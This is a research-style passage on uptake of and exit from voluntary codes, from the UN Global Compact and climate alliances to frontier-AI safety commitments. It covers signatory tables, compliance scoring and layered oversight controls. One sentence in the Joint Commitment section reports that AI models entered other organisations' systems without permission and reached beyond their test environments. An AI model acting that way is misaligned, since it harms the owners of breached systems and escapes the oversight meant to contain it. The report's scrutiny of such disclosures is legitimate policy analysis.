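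A company's home country may also affect how much its signature reveals. Kayser and colleagues found that companies with a record of selective disclosure were especially reluctant to join the Compact if they came from countries with strong norms of corporate transparency. They expected the same of companies from countries with many activists but did not find it.

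## Which firms leave, and when whole codes collapse

A firm that joins a code without changing its conduct may stay for years, because staying is little burden. Members leave in different ways, and a study that counts only one way can miss most departures.

| Way out | What the firm does | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Misses its reports until the organisers strike it off | Its name on a list of former members |
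| Announced withdrawal | Tells the organisers, and often the press, that it is leaving | A dated decision, sometimes with a reason |
| Silent neglect | Stays on the list but stops doing what the code asks | Nothing, until a deadline passes |
| End of the code | Nothing, or votes to close it | Every member leaves on the same day |

Members are often removed simply because they neglected to report by a deadline. In October 2013 the UN Global Compact began to require a report every two years from its NGOs, universities and other non-business members. Three years later Rasche (2016), a management scholar, noticed that their number had dropped from 5,332 to 2,983 within a month. About 44% of the original members had apparently not sent even one report.

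The Compact's rules also make it easier for a firm to return after a quiet lapse than after an honest resignation. The UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook*, which covers companies too, sets no waiting period for a firm delisted for not reporting. But if a firm withdraws because it cannot uphold the ten principles, the Compact generally recommends that it wait at least three years before reapplying. A firm that cannot uphold the principles but may want to rejoin therefore has a reason to let its reports lapse instead of resigning.

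### Small firms drop out of the Global Compact

In the first ten months of 2015 the UN Global Compact gained 1,072 business members and expelled 984 for not reporting, according to Rasche (2015), in *UN Global Compact Expels More Participants than New Participants Join*. The vast majority of the expelled firms had fewer than 250 employees. Rasche thought they either lacked the staff to write a report or saw too little value in membership, since a small firm known mainly in its own town gains little from a link with the UN. He expected membership to stagnate soon, but it kept growing. The Compact's running total of delisted participants rose by about 1,400 in roughly a year, to 20,587 in spring 2026.

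*Which firms leave multi‐stakeholder initiatives?* (Rasche, Gwozdz and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of these departures. It covers 15,853 businesses that belonged to the Compact at some time between 2000 and 2015. Small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. Firms that joined early were less likely to leave, and so were firms in countries where the Compact had a local network.

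An earlier conference version, *What Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (2018), covered the same number of firms over the same years and had similar findings on small firms and local networks. But it found that early joiners faced a *higher* risk of delisting. Neither abstract explains the reversal, but a likely reason is that the two versions treated time differently.

Suppose 100 firms join at the start of 2001 and 5% of those remaining leave each year, while another 100 join at the start of 2011 and 8% of those remaining leave each year. By the end of 2015, 54% of the early joiners have left but only 34% of the late joiners. A researcher who compares how many firms have left by 2015 will conclude that early joiners are less loyal, while one who compares the share of members leaving each year will conclude that they are more loyal. The result could also depend on whether a model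 counts the years before 2004, when the Compact introduced the measures behind its delistings. A firm that joined in 2000 spent at least four years with no risk of removal for not reporting.

Investors provide a real example of the same contradiction. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) is a UN-supported code launched in 2006. Its members promise to consider environmental and social matters when they invest. Zou (2023), in *Why Do Investment Companies Abandon Sustainability?*, found that early signatories were more likely to have left by 2021. Yet the risk of leaving peaked in members' third year and then fell, so the longest-serving members were among the least likely to leave next. The 2022 result for the Compact deserves more weight than Zou's conference draft, but it is safer to conclude that members become more settled with time than to conclude that early joiners are more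 committed.

The finding on size has a different weakness, because small firms are more likely to close or be bought, which also removes them from a code's list of members. Of the 723 investment managers that had left the PRI by 2021, 253 (35%) left because of a merger, takeover or closure. Researchers need to exclude such cases before treating the remaining departures as decisions about the code.

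Local networks may keep members by helping them with their reports, though organisers may have set them up where companies were already keen.

A firm's home country also matters. Countries with well-functioning public institutions lost a smaller share of their Compact members. The same seems true of countries that invest heavily abroad or compete well internationally, though the evidence is less clear. These findings help clarify the old argument over whether codes replace strong institutions or reflect them. A factory owner in a badly governed country may have more reason to join, to reassure foreign buyers, but may also find it harder to stay because she has no experience of public reporting and nobody nearby to ask.

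### What happens when a code asks for more

Zou followed 1,280 mutual fund companies from 55 countries. Of these companies, 125 left the PRI but stayed in business. Companies left sooner if they managed less money, had never reported voluntarily, or received less help from the PRI's staff. They also left sooner if their investment returns or their portfolios' sustainability ratings got worse.

Many investment companies left the PRI when it became stricter. Around September and October 2011, when the PRI published a draft of its compulsory reporting standard, about ten more companies left each month than the trend would predict. After the standard took effect in October 2013, more than two extra companies left each month. Departures caused by mergers and closures showed no such rise, which is good evidence that companies left because of something about the PRI itself. But the PRI also made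 its annual fee compulsory in 2011, and departing members cited the fee more often than any other reason, so reporting was probably not the only cause.

Leaving seems to have done these firms little harm. Few announced their exit, and many kept describing themselves as committed to sustainable investment. Clients did not withdraw money in the following year. The firms also put more of their funds into industries such as tobacco, gambling and fossil fuels, starting about ten months before they left, so at least some had changed course before giving up their membership.

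The PRI later began to expel members that fell below a minimum standard. Its chief executive at the time, Fiona Reynolds, told Reuters that some signatories were "very much there for the marketing". The first firms expelled were mainly small. The PRI remained large under the stricter rules. Atkin, who led it after Reynolds, wrote of more than 5,000 signatories.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

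In ordinary turnover, codes lose mostly small members, a few at a time, but the Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its largest members within weeks. Banks formed it in 2021 under the UN's environment programme and promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

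| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
| Later in December | Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley leaves |
| 7 January | JPMorgan Chase leaves |
| By 21 January | Five Canadian banks leave |
| April | The alliance gives members more flexibility |
| August | It pauses its work and asks members to vote on its future |
| 3 October | It closes |

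After JPMorgan left the Net Zero Banking Alliance, only three American members remained, all small (Global Trade Review, *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*). The six that left held about 62% of the American banking industry and 8% of the global market, according to Trellis. The Canadian banks TD, Bank of Montreal, National Bank, CIBC and Scotiabank also left, according to BankTrack (2025), while Royal Bank of Canada stayed for the moment. HSBC and Barclays left too.

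American banks faced political and legal pressure. Some Republican politicians had suggested that membership could breach antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. All six big banks left after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, and most gave no clear reason. Bloomberg's *Goldman Decides to Leave World's Top Climate Alliance for Banks* (2024) cites a person familiar with Goldman's thinking, who said the bank left mainly to comply with compulsory reporting rules, especially new ones in the European Union. That may be true of Goldman, but the election better explains why five competitors followed within about a month.

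Antitrust law makes membership itself a legal risk, because banks that promise each other to lend less to coal companies may look like a cartel, while a bank that decides to do so alone has made a business choice. A bank can therefore reduce its risk by leaving the alliance and keeping its climate targets. Five of the six big American banks did roughly that. Wells Fargo dropped its net-zero goals, but the other five still had theirs in early 2025, according to *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* by the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. The exits alone are therefore poor evidence that the banks' conduct got worse. Keeping the targets is also poor evidence of good conduct, because the Sierra Club considered them too weak.

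### Did the banks copy each other?

The election affected every American bank at once, so their exits could look coordinated even if none had watched the others. The Canadian exits suggest more strongly that banks followed one another, because Canada's government had not changed. However, several Canadian banks do a lot of business in the United States and faced the same legal threat.

If banks do watch each other, a code's survival can depend on a small difference in one bank's willingness to leave. Suppose ten banks belong to a code. The first will leave whatever the others do, the second will leave once one bank has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on. The first exit then leads all the others to leave. But if the second bank would wait for two exits instead of one, the first bank leaves and nobody follows. The two groups are almost identical, and you couldn't tell from a survey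 of their average commitment which one was about to collapse.

MPA's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance* reported that the head of the alliance's secretariat predicted more American departures in a letter to members on 31 December 2024. The alliance then relaxed its terms, but this could not remove the legal risk of belonging at all. In the final vote, members chose to end the membership and keep the guidance on setting climate targets. Any bank can still use the guidance, and it has no members whom politicians could accuse of collusion. Some banks continued with their net-zero plans, including Singapore's, according to Singapore Law Watch.

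### Which other codes survived

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar alliance for investment firms, suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that in October the initiative stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050. It kept its membership model but gave up the shared target, almost the reverse of what the banks' alliance did.

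Climate Action 100+, an initiative through which investors press large polluters to cut emissions, also lost American members. One group left after Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives wrote to 130 American companies asking for documents about their involvement. But pension funds, churches and universities mostly stayed, Inside Climate News reported, and asset owners with $5.5 trillion signed a letter of support. Asset owners invest their own or their beneficiaries' money, so unlike asset managers, they don't risk losing clients who dislike the initiative.

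The Equator Principles also lost a group of mostly American banks but carried on. They limit lending too, so it is hard to blame the collapse of the banks' alliance on American exits alone or on its limits on lending. But the Equator Principles limit lending through checks on individual projects and do not ask banks to move their whole business toward a common goal, which may make them easier to defend as ordinary risk management.

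The Global Compact's American membership has held up. More than 170 companies joined its American network in 2025, and the network ended the year with about 1,130 members, according to Sustainability Online's *More than 170 companies joined the UN Global Compact Network USA*. These figures don't show how many companies left.

The S&P stock index that favours members may help keep large American companies in the Compact. Elliott and Ko estimated that a typical eligible American firm had a 6.2% chance of being a member before the index began in 2019 and a 10.6% chance afterwards. Their coefficients imply that the chance would have risen to about 8.8% without the index, so the index accounts for a little under half of the rise. The estimate does not separate the index's effect on joining from its effect on staying.

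### Is leaving the reverse of joining?

In ordinary turnover, the factors that lead firms to join a code are largely the same ones that keep them in it. Large firms and firms with reporting experience are more likely to join and less likely to leave. Countries where the Compact has launched locally have more members, and firms with a local network leave less often. This fits the view that capacity to report matters more than fame, since a firm that finds the yearly report easy has little reason to quit.

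Many studies link joining to the number of members in a firm's industry or country, but the studies of the Compact and the PRI described here did not test whether members leave because their competitors have. The countries whose firms were slow to join are not necessarily those whose firms leave most often. American firms were slow to join the Compact, but the highest rates of departure from the PRI among investment companies were in Turkey (60%), South Korea (42%) and Vietnam (40%), some of which started with only a handful of members.

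In the banks' alliance, by contrast, the biggest American members left and the smallest stayed, probably because politicians had more reason to threaten JPMorgan than Climate First Bank. Scrutiny from important people may lead a prominent firm to join a code, and then to leave once those people object to it. A model based on ordinary departures would have ranked the six Wall Street banks among the members least likely to leave.

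## Which AI developers have joined which codes

Governments have offered frontier AI developers five main voluntary codes since 2023. Two, the G7's Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, are fully international, because several governments back them and neither is attached to a law. The European Union's code is a way to comply with an EU law, and the two White House agreements are national.

| Code | Kind | How a developer joins | Legal advantage |
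|---|---|---|---|
| White House Voluntary Commitments (2023) | National | Agrees to eight commitments | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Multilateral | Signs nothing, but can file a report with the OECD | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (2024) | Multilateral | Accepts the commitments and promises to publish a safety framework | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Regional, attached to a law | A senior executive signs a form | Easier proof of compliance with the AI Act |
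| White House Joint Commitment (2026) | National | A top executive signs alongside the president | None |

The next table shows how 12 leading developers responded to the four codes that companies can sign.

| Developer | Home | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code | Joint Commitment 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
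| Google | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| xAI | US | No | Yes | One chapter of three | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | France | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | China | No | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax | China | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | China | No | No | No | No |
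| **Joined in full** | | **6** | **10** | **6** | **5** |

A "no" in the table may mean only that the organisers never asked the company to join. Meta is the only developer in the table that publicly turned down a whole code.

### The first White House commitments and the Seoul pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple joined in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe them, the eight commitments covered:

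1. testing models for dangerous abilities;
2. sharing information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model;
4. rewarding outsiders who find flaws;
5. marking AI-generated sound and images;
6. reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do;
7. researching risks to society;
8. using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

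The promises were narrower than this list suggests. In July they applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. On a strict reading, a company whose models never passed that level had promised nothing about them. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to the company's own best existing model.

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea got 16 companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* lists them, including Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. Each signatory promised that before the next summit, in early 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures and limits severe risks. It also promised not to develop or deploy a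 model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

That last promise is less strict than it sounds because each company sets its own thresholds, much as members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care chose how much pollution to cut. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the duty to be open also allows a company to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though it should still give more detail to governments.

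### The Hiroshima code has reports but no signatures

The G7 governments agreed the Hiroshima code in 2023, under Japan's presidency. It has 11 commitments, including managing risks and reporting publicly. The G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies follow it, and the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. An organisation takes part by answering standard questions about its practices, and the OECD publishes the answers under the organisation's name. Of the four senses of adoption, participation in the framework measures reporting, not endorsement.

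The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's 2025 analysis of how developers manage risk drew on 20 submissions, according to its page on the *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. Version 2.0 of the framework is now open, and organisations can report at any time. The next analysis will include those that reported by 1 September 2026.

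Neither total measures uptake among AI developers, because companies that only use or sell other firms' AI can also report, and the OECD designed version 2.0 to attract more of them. If 40 organisations report next time and the extra 15 are banks and hospitals, the total will rise by 60% with no increase in the number of developers.

### What signing the EU code gets a company

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on every company that provides general-purpose AI models in the EU. Following the code of practice is one way to show compliance. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

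The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the advantages of signing. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to test its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

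These benefits go only to signatories, so the EU code fits the club explanation better than the other AI codes. The benefits became more valuable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine companies.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed in full, and xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. In April it had listed 28. Eight little-known companies, such as Accexible and Lawise, were no longer listed and one had been added, but none of the large developers had left. The eight may have withdrawn, which a signatory can do at any time, or the Commission may have decided that they didn't provide general-purpose models. If they withdrew, this resembles the Global Compact, which mostly loses small members.

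The code has meanwhile become more specific. Signatories meet the Commission's AI Office in a taskforce. At the July 2026 meeting, described in Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office explained that a developer's risk assessment can cover how people use a model after release as well as tests before it. It also limited to exceptional circumstances the use of "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer count only the danger its model adds to what already exists.

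A separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, has many more members. The Commission's first list included over 180 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That number doesn't show how many developers accept the rules for general-purpose models.

### Why Meta and xAI held back

Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025. It argued that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but without the easier route to compliance that the code offers signatories.

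Meta has signed the other three codes in the table. Under the EU code, unlike those three, an authority can check what a signatory does and act on what it finds. That may be one reason Meta refused to sign it, but it can't be the only one, because the same authority now supervises Meta anyway. Meta may also have wanted to avoid accepting the Commission's interpretation of the law in advance.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. Its objection was therefore presumably to the chapters on transparency and copyright, and it has to prove by other means that it meets those parts of the law.

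The American government was hostile to the code from the start, and Bertuzzi reports that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump later accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google under another law. Even so, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were still on the list of signatories in September. The big American banks, by contrast, left their climate alliance within weeks of the 2024 election. However, the banks could escape a legal risk by leaving, while an AI developer that leaves the EU code still has to comply with the AI Act.

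### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments but not this one. The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, describes four layers of control:

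1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around hacking, biology and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that before the companies signed, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

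The agreement has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and defended self-policing partly by arguing that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let a government institute test their models.

These six companies signed even though doing so may carry some legal risk. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes an argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. Researchers have suggested that a similar fear of lawsuits kept American firms out of the Global Compact.

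Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have had the board committee meet to review compliance |

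LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The deadlines make the agreement easier to check, because it is clear whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. Meeting a deadline shows less about the quality of the audit. As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, the agreement has no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring a lenient auditor.

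### Did anyone sign the Dumfries House Principles?

King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions and published ten principles on 4 December. Under these principles, AI should, among other things, serve people and the environment and be "safe, honest and transparent by design". The principles carry no penalties or duty to report.

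Reports disagree about whether any company joined. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) also cites the BBC, but only for the claim that the companies agreed to the principles, and reports that none formally signed. It adds that royal sources regarded the companies' help with the drafting and their presence at the launch as voluntary support. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* also says the companies agreed to the principles, while Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says Ditchley developed the principles "with" them. AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) covers the discussions and the launch but doesn't mention signatures.

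Probably nobody signed the AI principles that Ditchley announced. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), which closely follows Ditchley's announcement, lists no signatories, and an organiser with five famous signatures would normally advertise them.

The companies' public statements are not clear endorsements either. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the principles an important initiative. But he had stopped running Google's AI work in August, according to The National, so he may not have been committing Google to anything. George Osborne of OpenAI spoke in the announcement about developers' responsibility for safety but did not promise that OpenAI would follow the principles. Anthropic sent its regional policy leader to the launch.

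The number of developers that have joined therefore depends on what counts as joining. If it requires a signature, probably none of the 12 developers in the table has joined. If sending someone to the launch is enough, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have joined, which is five of the 12 (42%).

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues did the most detailed check of whether AI developers keep the commitments they sign. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to relevant staff. They gave each of the 16 signatories a point for every indicator that the company's own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed it had met.

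The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed a year later than most of the others.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The article also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but 17% fits its other figures. Each company could score up to three points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two each, and the other two companies that scored anything can only have scored one each, which makes eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

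Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and many of these got full marks automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Early signatories scored higher than late ones, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the most advanced developers.

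| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

These are largely the same result, because all six Forum members signed in July 2023. The only other company that signed then, Inflection, scored 37%, so signing early seems to go with a high score only for Forum members, though one company is weak evidence. Some companies earned a point for membership itself, because it counted as belonging to a group that shares information about risks. But one point out of 30 adds only about three percentage points, and the gap between members and others was 34.

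Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better. That is plausible, since the White House asked every company for the same commitments, including some that mostly don't develop models and so had few model weights to protect. A low score may mean that a commitment was irrelevant to the company.

The study cannot show whether signing the White House commitments changed companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign, such as xAI. OpenAI might have earned most of its 25 points without signing.

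### What public documents leave out

A score based on public documents can be too high or too low. A company may protect its weights well and publish nothing about it, because describing its defences would help a thief. It may also be unable to publish what it has shared with a government in confidence. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A zero from Wang and colleagues therefore means they found no adequate evidence, not that the company broke a commitment.

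Wang and colleagues also gave companies points for constructive steps, even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though, as the researchers note, the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

Vague wording made the scoring harder. For example, companies had promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, but nobody had defined what that meant. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. The items were yes-or-no questions and the average score was near 50%, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, which makes 76% only moderately good.

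Still, the need for secrecy is a weak justification for many of the zero scores. For each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company published evidence that it met the indicator, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Companies also scored only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and a reward scheme is of little use unless outsiders know about it.

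Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven signatories, a year after they signed, what they had done. All except Inflection replied. The magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information, and Wang and colleagues later found much the same with a fuller method.

### Missing and weakened safety frameworks

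The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one by November 2025, well after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and five companies from other countries.

In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks. More than half of the frameworks dated from 2025. The deadline may have prompted some of them, but over the same months the EU was drafting its code, which also requires a framework.

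A company can publish a framework that demands little of it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected from a young industry, because the criteria came from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

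Many promises in the frameworks left the company free to decide later, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" applied to major steps, including a pause in development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification. A revision may be reasonable, because a company can learn that a test was useless or a threshold was badly chosen. But without a record of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. Several companies also measured the risk of their models against what competitors had released. If one company releases a riskier model, the others can accept more risk without revising their policies.

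Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which has publicly urged the EU to enforce the AI Act vigorously, so they are not neutral. But they publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so others can check the scores. Like Wang and colleagues, they assessed documents rather than conduct.

New laws may give companies another reason to write cautious frameworks, since a company that promises less has fewer commitments to break. Stelling and colleagues note that California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it.

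### Are signatories of the EU code more open?

Two comparisons suggest that signatories of the EU code disclose slightly more than other developers, but neither shows that signing was the cause. Signatories scored an average of 11.2 points higher than non-signatories in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers on how much they reveal about their models. Most of the gap came from information about what happens after a model's release. Scores varied widely within both groups. Among the signatories, IBM scored well and xAI badly, while AI21 Labs scored well without signing. The paper says the code probably had little effect, since the Commission published it halfway through the research and could not yet impose fines.

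*MÖVE* (2026), a test of AI models for use in German public administration, found a smaller gap. It covered 39 models, 18 of them from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which had all signed. The signatories' models averaged 27.6 on transparency, against 26.3 for the others. Almost all of the difference came from documents on how customers may use a model, which a company selling access to its models needs anyway. The signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs.

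## Do the findings hold for frontier AI developers?

Nearly all the evidence on why firms join codes comes from manufacturers, banks, mining companies and other ordinary businesses. To apply it to frontier AI developers, we have to accept five premises:

1. The traits and pressures that predict joining also cause it.
2. AI developers resemble the firms that researchers studied.
3. The same pressures act on them.
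4. AI codes ask for things comparable to what earlier codes asked for.
5. Wide uptake is what matters.

If all five are true, organisers can use the findings to design an AI code that more developers will join, and AI will be safer as a result. Forecasting who will join doesn't require all five, because a correlation can predict well even if nobody knows its cause, as long as conditions stay the same.

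### Do the predictors cause firms to join?

The best causal evidence comes from events that changed the benefits or requirements of membership. Eligible American firms became more likely to belong to the Global Compact once membership helped them get into a stock index, and investment companies left the Principles for Responsible Investment when reporting became compulsory.

These events show that benefits and burdens affect membership, but not that size or fame does. Large firms may have joined the Compact because the UN invited them, or because they already had staff who could write the reports. If invitations explain why large firms were more likely to join, size won't predict which AI developers join once an organiser has invited them all.

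However, researchers can observe some of the causes directly in AI. There are so few developers that researchers can ask each one whether it was invited to join, which nobody recorded for the thousands of firms in the Compact studies. The first premise probably holds for benefits and burdens, but it is doubtful for traits such as size.

### Twelve famous firms

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba are the kind of large listed multinational that is common in the research samples. Most of those samples also lean towards rich countries, as does the AI industry. Most global companies developing advanced AI are based in a G7 country, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025).

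The other developers are less like the firms studied. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned when they signed the Seoul commitments, while the main studies cover listed companies. Kayser and colleagues also left out software and internet firms.

A bigger problem is that size and fame vary too little among AI developers to explain much about who joins. Amazon has far more employees than Mistral, but both can afford to write a safety report, and governments know both. Ten of the 12 developers in the earlier table joined the Seoul commitments, giving odds of 5 to 1. In de Paula Cidade Miranda's simplest model, a firm with twice as many staff had odds of joining about 1.46 times as high. If the same effect held for AI developers, doubling every developer's staff would raise the odds to 7.3 to 1 and the expected number of signatories from 10 to about 10.6.

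Twelve firms also give a very imprecise estimate of how willing such firms are to sign. If *p* is the share that signed, *n* the number of firms and *z* is 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval, Wilson's, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 10 signatories out of 12 firms, the underlying rate of signing could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. With 1,000 signatories out of 1,200, the same share, the range would be 81% to 85%.

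The interval is already wide, but it is still too narrow because the formula assumes that each developer decides independently. If the correlation between any two developers' decisions were 0.2, the 12 would provide about as much information as four independent firms, and the interval would run from roughly 35% to 98%. Since 10 of these 12 are known to have joined, the interval matters only when somebody uses that count to predict participation in the next code.

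Small numbers also make it hard to test whether any trait matters. Of the 12 developers, only DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed out of the Seoul commitments. Both are Chinese, while all eight developers from other countries joined. Even this apparently strong link with home country could be due to chance. If two of the 12 were picked at random, both would be among the four Chinese firms 9% of the time (six of the 66 possible pairs), and researchers usually want a figure below 5%. With only two non-signatories, a shared trait could meet that threshold only if at most three developers had it.

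An advantage of a small group is that researchers can study each member closely, by interviewing its staff and comparing its responses to different codes. Meta signed the Seoul commitments and both White House agreements but refused the EU code. Its size and fame cannot explain the difference, because it was the same company each time. The comparison isn't clean, since the EU code differs from the others in several ways. Still, researchers can probably learn more from it about why developers refuse than from a regression on 12 firms.

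### Competition between developers and between governments

AI developers respond to some of the pressures that affect other firms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is better evidence of imitation than a list of companies that signed on the same day, because Anthropic moved first and OpenAI referred to its commitment.

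Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists seven companies that published safety frameworks or updates around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. This earlier burst of activity is harder to interpret, because the companies may have copied each other, but the Seoul commitments had also given them the same deadline.

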